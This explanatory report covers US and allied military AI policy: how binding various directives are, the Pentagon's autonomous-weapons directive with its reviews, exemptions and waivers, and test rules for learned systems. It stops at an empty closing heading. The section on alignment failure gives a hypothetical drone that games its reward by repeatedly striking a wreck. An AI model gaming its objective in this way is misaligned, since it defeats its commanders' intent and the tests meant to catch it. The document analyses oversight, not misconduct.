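# What allied military AI policies require for testing, assurance and human judgment

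## Which military documents bind, and the terms they use

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance images, plan supplies and suggest targets to commanders. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon system, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A decision-support system only proposes targets or actions, and a person decides. The main US text on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a 2012 version. Britain published a defence AI strategy in 2022 and a directive in 2024, and Australia, Canada, France, Japan and NATO have their own texts.

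These documents deal with roughly the same questions: how much a human has to decide, and how anyone can trust software whose behaviour nobody wrote out line by line. Some are rules that can stop a weapon programme, while others only state aims, often in equally formal language. A reader who takes every "must" as binding will overestimate the force of much of what militaries have published.

### From treaties down to principles

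A treaty ranks first because it binds the state, and a government can't get out of it by rewriting its own policy. A statute binds the government until the legislature changes it, and it overrides any policy a ministry writes for itself. For example, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), the Pentagon's rulebook for making internal rules, gives precedence to the Inspector General Act of 1978 if the rulebook conflicts with the independence of the department's inspector general. A presidential order binds the executive branch, but the next president can revoke it.

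The department's own rules come next. (In October 2025 its head ordered officials to use the title "Department of War". Older documents keep "Department of Defense", but both names refer to the same department.) A directive sets policy and assigns responsibilities, and the secretary or deputy secretary normally signs it. An instruction serves a similar purpose within one senior official's field, and that official signs it. A manual gives detailed procedures. A directive-type memorandum covers urgent matters and lasts two years unless extended.

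The secretary can also make policy by memorandum, outside this process, and the department does not make those memorandums public on its website. A published directive therefore may not reflect current policy. Under the January 2026 rules, an ordinary directive can be at most 12 pages long and cannot contain procedures. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* is 24 pages long, so without a waiver, any reissue under those rules would have to drop material or become a different kind of document, perhaps one signed by a less senior official.

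All of these papers bind only the department. Any requirement it wants to impose on the public or on other agencies has to go into the Code of Federal Regulations. A directive therefore binds a company that builds targeting software for the Pentagon only through the company's contract. Contract terms are hard to rank because they bind only the two parties, who can change them by agreement, yet they may constrain the supplier more than anything the secretary signs.

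The word "manual" can also refer to legal guidance rather than a book of procedures. In *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, the Department of Defense describes that manual as authoritative legal guidance. Doctrine, the armed forces' agreed teaching on how to fight, is less binding still. Under an older Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, forces were to follow joint doctrine unless the commander judged that exceptional circumstances called for something else. This exception is wide because the commander is bound by the doctrine but also decides when it stops applying.

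Strategies and statements of principle bind least. A strategy announces aims, and principles name qualities that a government wants its systems to have. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They compel little on their own, but a stronger document can make them requirements. The 2023 directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the five principles, and for some weapons senior reviewers must confirm that there are plans to achieve this. It is unclear how much this check demands, because one of the principles is to take "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias" and nobody has specified how many steps are needed or how much bias is acceptable.

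The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) contains both a directive (Part 1) and guidance (Part 2). It is a joint service publication, the ministry's usual format for internal rules. The ministry has since called Part 1 its principal policy framework for the safe and responsible adoption of AI.

### Must, will and should

The Department of War's *DoW Issuance Style Guide* (2025) defines the verbs Pentagon drafters use for requirements and options. "Must" means an action is mandatory, "will" means the department requires it now or later, and "may" means it is optional. The guide requires drafters to replace "shall" with "must", "will" or a plain active verb, though treaties and statutes still use "shall" for a duty.

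"Should" is a stronger term in US issuances than in the British directive. In a US issuance, it means that an official has to act unless there is a justifiable reason not to. In the British directive, it marks good practice, which staff ought to consider and apply as far as they can, but which is not compulsory.

"Will" causes trouble too, because English also uses it for predictions. Under the 2023 directive, autonomous weapons "will go through rigorous" checks of their hardware and software. That is an order. In the same paragraph comes the sentence that these measures "will provide sufficient confidence" that the weapons work as expected, which is a forecast, or perhaps a wish. Nobody can obey it. (The style guide is also almost three years younger than the directive, so its definitions fit the older text only loosely.)

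Part 1 defines the British "must" as a compulsory requirement, but the Ministry of Defence allows for teams that can't yet comply. Its cover note to the same document calls the publication "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development, and advises those teams to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance.

### Five questions to put to a sentence

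Since the verb doesn't settle whether a sentence binds, it helps to put five questions to it.

1. Whom does it bind?
2. What act does it require?
3. Before which decision does the act have to happen?
4. Who verifies that it happened?
5. What follows if it did not, and who can waive it?

The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) says that "Defence must prioritise research, development and experimentation". Despite the word "must", this is a statement of intent, which is reasonable in a strategy. "Defence" means the ministry and its armed services, so no particular official is responsible, and "prioritise" is too vague for anyone to show that it hasn't been done. No decision depends on whether it is done, and the sentence provides for no check or consequence.

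Under the 2023 directive, certain autonomous weapons "must be approved" before formal development. The heads of the services and agencies must submit such weapons, and three officials decide: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must first verify seven listed points. For a major programme, formal development begins at Milestone B, a fixed step in the purchasing process, so the approval must exist by then. A second approval is required before the weapon enters service. If the officials refuse, the Department of Defense's flow chart ends with "Do not develop or field the system." The deputy secretary can waive the approval in cases of urgent military need.

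A reader can answer all five questions from that sentence, which makes it a binding requirement. The directive doesn't define urgent need, set an expiry date for waivers or include a penalty for an official who fields the weapon anyway. But someone with access to the files could check whether the department had obeyed the requirement, which isn't possible for the line from the strategy.

### Testing and assurance of a learned system

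Much of what these documents require concerns testing, and a program that labels each vehicle in drone pictures as a tank, a lorry or an ambulance can illustrate the terms they use. In older software, an engineer would write the rules for telling the vehicles apart, but a learned system gets its behaviour from data or reward. In this example, engineers give the program thousands of labelled pictures, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts its internal numbers until most of its labels are correct. A formula called the loss function scores the errors during training. If it counts all errors equally, training discourages mistaking an ambulance for a tank no more strongly than mistaking a tank for a lorry.

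Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, explains that engineers can trace a requirement for ordinary software down to the detail that meets it. For a learned system, a large part of the requirement is expressed imprecisely, through the training data. When a learned system fails a test, it can be hard to know what to change.

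Verification means checking the product against its specification. If the specification requires correct labels for 95 per cent of vehicles in daylight, a tester runs the recogniser on pictures and counts the correct labels. Validation means checking the product against what the user needs. The recogniser could label every vehicle correctly and still fail validation, because the commander may have needed to know which tanks were hostile, which the label "tank" wouldn't show. Military documents usually abbreviate verification and validation as V&V.

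Test and evaluation, or T&E, overlaps with this. Dstl defines a test as a pass-or-fail check of one function, and an evaluation as an overall judgement based on many tests and experimental use. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system and can fix what they find. For the recogniser it would include pictures held back from training, because the system could do well on pictures it has already seen and still fail on new ones. Operational testing puts the system into realistic conditions, with trained operators and an opponent who interferes. For the recogniser, this could mean flying the drone over an exercise ground where the other side has covered its lorries with nets and set out inflatable tanks. At the Pentagon, different officials oversee developmental and operational testing.

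No test covers everything, so a careful developer states an operating envelope, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For the recogniser, these might be daylight, a given range of heights, a certain camera and no snow. Dstl compares using a system outside its envelope to driving a vehicle designed for American interstates on British country roads. The software will accept far more inputs than the envelope covers. A simple recogniser whose only labels are tank, lorry and ambulance will assign one of them even to a photograph of a wedding cake. Some expected inputs can also cause problems, such as pictures from a faulty camera or ones that an enemy has tampered with.

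An average score can hide poor performance in these regions. Suppose the envelope does include snow, and 50 of 10,000 test pictures show it. A recogniser that got every snow picture wrong and every other picture right would score 99.5 per cent. Dstl therefore wants test inputs to be numerous, evenly spread and representative of the conditions that matter in context. It also wants new tests whenever the data, algorithm or hardware changes, which is a heavy demand for software that is constantly revised.

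Assurance is justified confidence, though not a guarantee, that a system will behave as required in its stated use. Engineers call the recorded evidence, and the argument that connects it, an assurance case. The evidence covers both the process (whether the team followed sound methods) and the product (what the trials found). It should include attempts to make the system misbehave, and in Dstl's view a team that has found no negative evidence probably hasn't looked hard enough. The amount of assurance a system needs depends on how likely and how bad a failure would be, how many copies will run, and for how long. A recogniser on three drones for a week needs less than the same recogniser in thousands of missiles, and calling either one "assured" means very little without naming the use and the envelope.

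### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, requires a legal review of new weapons, separate from trials of how they behave. In the text reproduced by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether using it would "in some or all circumstances" break the Protocol or any other international law that applies to the state. For a missile that carries the vehicle recogniser, the reviewing lawyer would want to know how often the recogniser mistakes ambulances for tanks, and in what conditions, so the legal review depends heavily on the test results.

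The vast majority of states are party to the Protocol, according to the ICRC's *Legal Review of New Weapons*. Britain, Australia, Canada, France and Japan are among them. The United States is not, as Lawfare notes. It signed the treaty on 12 December 1977, the day it opened for signature, but never ratified it. A paper on Chatham House's website records that US officials agreed to sign only on the understanding that a full military, legal and policy review would come before any decision to ratify.

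Article 36 therefore does not oblige the Pentagon to review weapons, but the Pentagon's own policy does. The Department of Defense told the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that an authorized attorney must review the intended purchase of a weapon for consistency with US law and the country's international obligations, including arms control and the law of war, though no single procedure applies. The reason for these reviews is that a state outside the Protocol must still obey other law and needs to know whether a new weapon would break it. The ICRC argues in its guide to these reviews that every state has this interest, whether or not it is party to the Protocol. For weapons that go to the three senior officials, the 2023 directive also requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and another legal review before fielding.

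Article 36 meets the first three of the five questions: it binds the state, requires a determination, and specifies the stages in a weapon's life when that determination must be made. It doesn't meet the last two, because it has no provision for verifying the review and no consequence for skipping it. Each state sets up its own procedure, and when the ICRC wrote its page *Review of new weapons*, it knew of only a few countries with a formal one. Although Article 36 is the highest-ranking text, it can therefore be easier to neglect than a departmental directive that requires three signatures.

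### Malfunction and alignment failure

An alignment failure occurs when a system competently pursues something other than what its designers or commanders intended. This can happen without anything breaking, unlike a malfunction, in which a fault such as a fogged camera or a software crash causes the system to do its job badly or not at all.

Suppose engineers train a drone in simulation and reward it for every hit on a vehicle. It may learn to strike the same burnt-out lorry repeatedly, because wrecks don't move and every hit counts. The drone would score very well, and more testing against the same score wouldn't reveal the problem, which is that the engineers rewarded something different from what the commander wanted.

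The Department of Defense's 2023 directive defines "failure" to include an inability "to perform as intended or designed", which is broad enough to cover both cases. It lists causes ranging from human error and coding mistakes to jamming and decoys. The list is expressly open-ended, but it does not mention a learned goal that departs from the commander's intent.

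## The US directive on autonomy in weapon systems

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023), which helped found the Stop Killer Robots campaign, says the United States was the first country to publish such a detailed policy on these weapons. The department must update or cancel its directives within ten years, and the present version took effect on 25 January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who headed the Pentagon office that rewrote it, told reporters that "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy" had driven the release, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023).

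Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, later gave weightier reasons for the 2023 update. The war in Ukraine had shown why a force might need weapons that keep working when jamming cuts the link to a remote pilot. Many people in the Pentagon also wrongly believed that the 2012 directive banned autonomous weapons. The 2023 version does not ban them either. President Trump ordered another update in June 2026, due in early September, but no new version had been published by early December, so the 2023 directive is still the latest public text.

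### Which weapons fall under it

The directive categorizes weapons mainly by whether an operator or the weapon selects the targets, and much less by how advanced the technology is. An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also selects and engages targets by itself, but it is designed so that operators can "intervene and terminate engagements", even if the weapon fails, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

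Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends heavily on the phrase "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. If an officer fires a missile at the six tanks beside a certain bridge, the missile is semi-autonomous, even if its software tracks the tanks and steers it on the final approach. If the officer sends the same missile into a valley to destroy any tank of a given model, it is autonomous.

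Some "fire and forget" missiles are harder to classify because they lock on to a target only after launch. They still count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics and procedures "maximize the probability" that the seeker will detect only the targets the operator selected. The category therefore depends partly on planned use, which is easier to change than hardware. The directive addresses this by requiring combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US operations, to get specific approval before using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous.

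The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided or manually guided munitions, mines, unexploded ordnance, or any system that isn't a weapon. It binds only the Department of Defense. Human Rights Watch points out that this leaves out the CIA, which has used armed drones.

The exclusion that matters most for AI is the one for systems that aren't weapons. A program that reads sensor feeds and proposes targets may shape an attack more than the missile does, yet fall outside the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues for changing the definition so that this software counts as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also wants the definitions updated, but not replaced.

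### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The directive's central sentence requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". A designer meets this duty by making that judgment possible. A separate paragraph requires the people who authorize, direct or operate the weapon to use "appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

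Because the sentence mentions commanders as well as operators, the judgment can come from someone who approved the mission hours earlier and many miles away. The judgment is also over "the use of force", which is broader than the choice of each target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that people must help decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it manually.

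The directive requires designers to provide an interface that trained operators can readily understand, for example because it shows which actions are theirs and which are the system's. The interface must also give feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgment. An inspector could check most of these requirements, but it is hard to check whether judgment is "appropriate".

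A "human in the loop" usually means a person who selects or approves each target. The phrase does not appear in the directive, and Horowitz writes that the omission was intentional. He thinks the word "loop" implies continuous human oversight, which even conventional weapons lack. One of his examples is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly, but can switch it to an automatic mode when there are too many incoming threats for a person to track. Horowitz thinks the human judgment lies in the commander's decision to use the gun and the operator's decision to turn on the automatic mode.

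Horowitz then imagines an air-to-air missile in a place where communications don't work. A commander authorizes force and an operator launches the missile, which turns on its seeker and uses a vision algorithm to find its target. Nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz considers this acceptable too, and compares it to the radar-guided missiles already in service. A harder case is a drone that hunts enemy bombers on orders from a commander who stays accountable for the mission. An autonomous tank would be harder still, since it could meet many kinds of targets and circumstances, and he would expect people to supervise it closely.

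The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further human input after activation. An unnamed Pentagon official was therefore wrong to claim in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", as reported in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The United States does promise a human in the loop for decisions on nuclear weapons, but that promise comes from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

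### The dispute over "appropriate"

Human Rights Watch objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what an appropriate level of judgment is, or who determines it. The second question has a partial answer, because the reviewing officials decide for weapons that go to senior review, and the service or agency that develops the weapon decides for the rest.

The lack of a definition for "appropriate" is harder to defend. A 2018 US government white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term because there is "not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon. This flexibility makes sense for a weapon like the Phalanx, because requiring a person to approve every shot would defeat the purpose of its automatic mode.

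But this only explains why the directive sets no single level of human judgment. It could still list what reviewers should weigh, such as how long the weapon will search, how large an area it will cover and whether civilians are likely to be there. Without such a list, it's difficult to see which weapon would fail to meet the standard, because someone always decides to launch. Horowitz does require the human decision to be informed, and that requirement probably gives the standard most of its effect. A commander who launches a missile that uses a vision algorithm can judge the use of force only as well as anyone can predict what the missile will attack, so the commander's judgment depends heavily on testing.

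Human Rights Watch prefers a standard of "meaningful human control", which it says covers both the mental judgment and the physical act. Horowitz replies that many precision-guided weapons already in use don't meet that standard. The two sides also disagree about a deletion. One aim of the 2012 text was to prevent failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", and the 2023 version omits those words. An unnamed official told campaigners that "control" had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment". This explanation is strange, because the deleted words were about hijacking, which is hard to confuse with a commander's judgment. The deletion changed little in practice, because other paragraphs still require protection against interference by unauthorized parties.

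### The two senior reviews

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both senior reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the review before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the review before fielding. At each review, all three officials must approve. A working group supports them, with members from the department's legal, testing and AI offices, among others.

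Each review has seven points to verify, and they don't match exactly.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design has the capabilities that commanders and operators need | Demonstrations show that the system, doctrine and training allow appropriate judgment and lawful use |
| Time, area and other limits | The design keeps attacks within them | No separate point |
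| Risk to non-targets | The design and the planned use account for it | No separate point |
| Safety and security | The design minimizes failures | Protections are in place, and someone monitors changes in environment, data inputs and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions and have shown that reprogramming is fast enough |
| Training | No separate point | Operators and commanders have and use adequate training and doctrine |
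| Interface | No separate point | Trained operators can readily understand it and switch functions off |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | Deployment and use will be consistent with them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

Before fielding, the officials verify that tests "assess" the weapon's reliability and performance, but the directive sets no passing score. On a literal reading, a weapon that testers had examined thoroughly and found to be poor would meet this requirement, although the officials could (and presumably would) refuse approval. The directive tasks the under secretary for research and engineering with overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but contains no thresholds itself.

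It is also odd that the limits on time and area appear only in the first list. Under the directive's general policy, testing should give confidence that a weapon will keep to them, so this may just be untidy drafting. But the officials who sign before fielding don't have to check whether the finished weapon keeps to the limits set on paper.

The directive's points on AI depend on another document, the department's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. A congressional audit found that the office overseeing responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). A reviewer can mark a system as consistent with the pathway, but the department has few people whose main job is to know what consistency involves.

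Neither review applies to laboratory research, early prototypes or field experiments. But the directive counts a weapon as fielded once the department makes it available for operational use, even if it is a prototype. A service could fly an armed prototype on a test range without senior approval, but it would need that approval to send the same aircraft to a war, even as an experiment.

Horowitz describes the reviews as a simple checklist drawn from rules that all weapons must already meet. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that the directive is "not a policy of self-restraint". Both Horowitz and Wareham treat the review as a way to field autonomous weapons properly, but they disagree about whether that is enough.

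### Exemptions and waivers

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior reviews and go through the ordinary approval process:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with personnel, or vehicles and ships with people on board, by attacking materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) in response to "time-critical or saturation attacks";
- operator-supervised weapons that attack materiel to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels;
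- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023, and it lacks the condition about time-critical or saturation attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". If a robot dog carrying supplies could come under attack, its owner could arm it with an autonomous cannon without senior approval. It could then fight any enemy tanks it encountered, which would count as materiel even though they usually have people inside.

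The 2023 version also extended the exemption for base defence to weapons that are "not co-located with the installation", which allows distance between the weapon and the base. Breaking Defense read this more broadly, to mean that the human supervisor can be far from the weapon and that the weapon may still fire if the network between them fails. An exempt weapon must also be operator-supervised, meaning that its design lets an operator intervene. But the worry has some basis, because the exemption does not expressly require the weapon to stop firing when the operator loses contact.

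The services and agencies submit weapons for review, so they presumably make the first judgment about whether their own programmes are exempt. Purchasing guidance must require a written record of the decision, and the working group gives advice on request. The directive does not require an outsider to check the decision.

A waiver is a more visible way to avoid the reviews. Any of the four officials who serve as reviewers may request one from the deputy secretary. It can remove the approval requirement and the lists of points to verify. The duties to test, to conduct legal reviews and to design systems that allow for human judgment remain, because they are in other parts of the directive. A service with a waiver would still have to test rigorously, but three senior officials would no longer ask to see the evidence.

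### Limits on an attack, and ways to stop it

A weapon must complete its attacks within a timeframe, a geographic area and other environmental and operational constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it must terminate the attack or get more operator input before continuing. The 2012 version had no geographic limit, and Human Rights Watch considers its addition an improvement. The directive sets no maximum number of hours or square miles, so a commander can choose a long search over a large area.

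A missile with no radio link cannot get further instructions from its operator, so its own software has to end the attack. This works if the software can detect that the missile has left its area or run out of time. It works much less well if the missile has misidentified an ambulance as a tank, because the software then detects no error.

The directive also incorporates the department's principle that AI should be "governable", which includes the ability "to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". It is unclear how that applies to Horowitz's missile, which nobody can overrule after launch. Perhaps it is enough that the department could withdraw the remaining missiles. Only operator-supervised weapons must, by definition, let a person stop an attack in progress.

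### Failure and retesting

The glossary defines failure as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality" and includes any "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". The duty to minimize failures is narrower, because the glossary explains minimizing as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It adds that this doesn't mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". A weapon that wrongly held its fire would therefore meet the definition of failure, but the duty to minimize failures would not cover it.

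The 2023 directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. The 2012 definition referred to force "resulting in damage" to them. Human Rights Watch fears that the new wording does not cover a strike that hits the right target but harms civilians indirectly. The rest of the 2023 definition partly addresses this concern, because it includes unacceptable collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

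After a weapon's initial operational testing, any further change must undergo appropriate verification and testing, at the direction of the department's operational test director, to check that critical safety features have not degraded. Testers must also look for new "operating states". A drone's states might be searching, tracking, attacking and returning. Each new or revised state needs its own tests. A change in how the system moves between states, such as an update that lets the drone go straight from searching to attacking, may require new operational testing of the whole system.

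The Congressional Research Service lists machine learning as one cause of a change that would require retesting, though the directive doesn't use the term. Retraining surely counts as a change to the system, but the rules on operating states don't cover it well. A retrained drone might have the same four states and the same paths between them, yet identify as tanks what it used to identify as lorries. It would need "appropriate" tests, and the testers would decide how many. A weapon that kept learning during a mission would be a bigger problem, since nobody could retest it between attacks.

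An approved weapon may also need another senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. The directive does not define "substantially", so a series of small software updates might never trigger a new review, even if together they greatly changed the weapon's behavior. Testers must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the system on new data. This is a sensible requirement for a learned system, but it adds to the testing work because each correction has to be tested too.

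### What the public and Congress can find out

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Breaking Defense wrote that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had the combination of features that triggers a review, or that any that did had received a waiver. In August 2023 a senior Pentagon expert said that the department had started using the new process but that the details were classified, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. A spokesperson later refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon and gave no reason.

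According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had not publicly confirmed by March 2026 whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the reviews have ever stopped or improved a weapon. Secrecy about a weapon's design is understandable, but the department could publish the number of reviews and refusals without revealing much.

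Congress has used the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law, to get better access to information. The fiscal 2024 act requires the defence secretary to tell the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons. The fiscal 2025 act adds a yearly report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

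Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the department to notify the committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). The notice must describe the weapon, give the rationale and state how long the department expects the waiver to last. It must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. This makes a waiver harder to hide, but the weapon could already have been in combat for four weeks when the notice arrives. The requirement also doesn't cover a service's decision that its weapon is exempt, which may be the easier way to avoid a review.

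### The overdue update

The presidential order of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and called for a review every year after that. A week after the order, Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the risks of a rapid revision. He asked how the department would limit those risks if it sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the role of human judgment. Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritize reliability, but he also wanted Congress to put the human role in decisions about force into law, which the Senate's draft defence bill would partly do.

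Three months after the deadline, the department had still not published a reissued directive, so there is no new text to compare with the old. The policy may still have changed, because the secretary could have altered it in an unpublished memorandum, and the department need not publish its notice to Congress.

The Pentagon's plans for a new command may force a revision of the 2023 directive. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command, for drones and other uncrewed systems, is due to begin operating by October 2027, and that officials want it to have purchasing powers like those of a military service. The directive makes the military departments, Special Operations Command, and the defence agencies and field activities responsible for submitting weapons for senior review. A new combatant command that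 developed its own autonomous weapons would still need the approvals, but the directive would not give it a duty to request them unless that list were amended.

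## How the US military must test learned systems

The weapons directive requires realistic tests, and other documents explain how to conduct them. Two of these, both from the Department of Defense, took effect on 9 December 2024. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) governs operational and live-fire testing of the systems the department buys, from missiles to business software. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Because the manual isn't limited to weapons, it can cover programs that recommend targets, which the directive doesn't cover.

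Both come from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress created in 1983 to evaluate new systems independently and report to lawmakers every year. At the end of August 2026, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Instructions*, still included the instruction and showed no changes to it. The manual is still on the department's website, which is weaker evidence that it remains in force. According to GAO, the audit agency of Congress, the Pentagon planned as of March 2026 to revise its testing policies by the end of the year, so new versions may be close.

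The instruction refers anyone testing an AI system to manual 5000.97, but the AI manual is number 5000.101. The mismatch is presumably left over from an earlier draft.

### Who has to test, and who checks

Every programme in the acquisition system, including secret ones, must be tested. Each service designates a test agency to plan and run the trials. The director oversees only listed programmes. The law puts major programmes on the list, and the director can add others because of their cost, military importance or interest to Congress.

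Operational testing of a listed programme can't begin until the director approves the plan. If the testers can't carry out the whole plan, the director has to agree to the changes. If they lose required data, the test remains incomplete unless the director waives the requirement. The director then reports independently to the secretary's office and the defence committees of Congress. For an unlisted programme, the test agency still writes a plan and a report but doesn't need the director's approval.

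A major programme must undergo an initial operational test before full-rate production. Trained operators use a production-standard system under realistic combat conditions. The manufacturer's employees may do only the jobs they would do in a real deployment. Otherwise, company engineers could correct the software's mistakes during the test, and the testers would not learn how it performs when soldiers use it.

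A bad test result doesn't automatically stop production. When the under secretary for acquisition is in charge of a purchase, that official must consider the test reports, but the instruction sets no score below which the purchase must end. Strangely, the rules are stricter about sharing data than about hitting the right target. A programme that exchanges data with other parts of the department must have an interoperability certificate before it is fielded.

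Faster purchasing routes have lighter testing rules. A programme in the "middle tier", which is for rapid prototyping and rapid fielding, holds an operational demonstration. If the system will go straight into service, testers must run the demonstration like an initial operational test, so the rules may differ little from the standard route's at first. The difference grows after fielding, because middle-tier and urgent purchases are exempt from the instruction's follow-on tests, which examine a system again when its software, mission or environment changes. Directive 3000.09 sets its own retesting requirements for weapons, but a target-recommendation program bought by one of these routes would depend on the manual's monitoring rules.

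### What goes into a test plan

For a learned system like the vehicle recogniser, the Department of Defense manual divides the data into four sets. Engineers train the model on one set of pictures and use another to tune its settings. They share a third with the testers to measure what the finished model can do. The testers keep the fourth, the independent test set, away from the engineers. It must represent real operations, repeat no pictures from the other three sets, and include examples unlike the training data, such as lorries under nets if the training pictures had none. If the engineers saw these pictures, they could tune the model to them without meaning to, and a high score would then be weak evidence that the model works on new pictures.

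The programme manager appoints a "trusted agent" who helps to choose the test data. A manager who needs a good result has a conflict of interest in making that appointment, although the test organizations must take part in it.

The test strategy must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Suppose the recogniser labels 100 vehicles as tanks and 90 of them are tanks. Its precision is 90 per cent. If the pictures contain 120 tanks in total, its recall is 75 per cent, because it found 90 of the 120. Low precision is more dangerous for an ambulance that could be mistaken for a tank, while low recall is more dangerous for soldiers waiting for someone to destroy the tanks. The manual doesn't set a minimum for either measure, and each programme takes its minimums from its own requirements.

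Testers must also gather evidence of how the system performs across the full range of conditions in which it will operate. Their plans must account for conditions that could push it beyond its expected limits, including data that an enemy has poisoned. They are to do this by choosing test cases "within the specific performance envelope(s)". Read literally, this rules out testing the system beyond those limits. But the independent test set has to allow for erroneous inputs and unfamiliar examples, so a sensible tester would also choose cases outside the envelope.

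The rules on human-machine teaming are more demanding than anything in the weapons directive. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its envelope, and whether they can recognize unexpected behaviour and react to it. A simple interface could do badly here, because an operator who sees only the word "tank" on a screen can't know whether the recogniser responded to the gun barrel or to the mud around it. Testers must also evaluate "the existence of confidence" between the user and the system, but confidence is only useful if the system is reliable, and an operator could trust a terrible recogniser completely. They also measure how often the system "performed unintended tasks", which could catch an alignment failure if somebody notices that the task was unintended.

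For a system that keeps learning, the plan must state when, how and how often the model trains, whether it trains during the trials, and what testing each round of training requires. The programme manager must set triggers for new tests, such as the passage of time or a change of mission. After fielding, the test organizations must help to detect drift, a shift in the system's input data away from the data it was trained on, and support ways to return to an earlier version if performance becomes a problem. The manual doesn't ban learning in the field, but it requires testers to describe unexpected behaviour as the system learns, which could mean testing for as long as the system is in use.

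Testing the model as part of the complete system is mandatory, but tests of the model by itself for bias, instability and performance under attack are optional, because the list of them begins with "may include". If they are skipped, the rest of the weapon could hide a flaw in the recogniser during the trials, and an update to another part could then expose it. That risk remains even though commanders care mainly about the complete weapon and live-fire tests have to cover several kinds of attack on the AI. The manual uses "should" for the duty to train on data that represents real operations, and in Pentagon drafting that word is more than advice.

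The director can approve exceptions to the manual for systems on the oversight list. The manual names nobody who can approve them for other systems, so it is unclear who could exempt a small programme from the rules, or who would notice if its managers made an exception without approval.

### What a clean run of trials can prove

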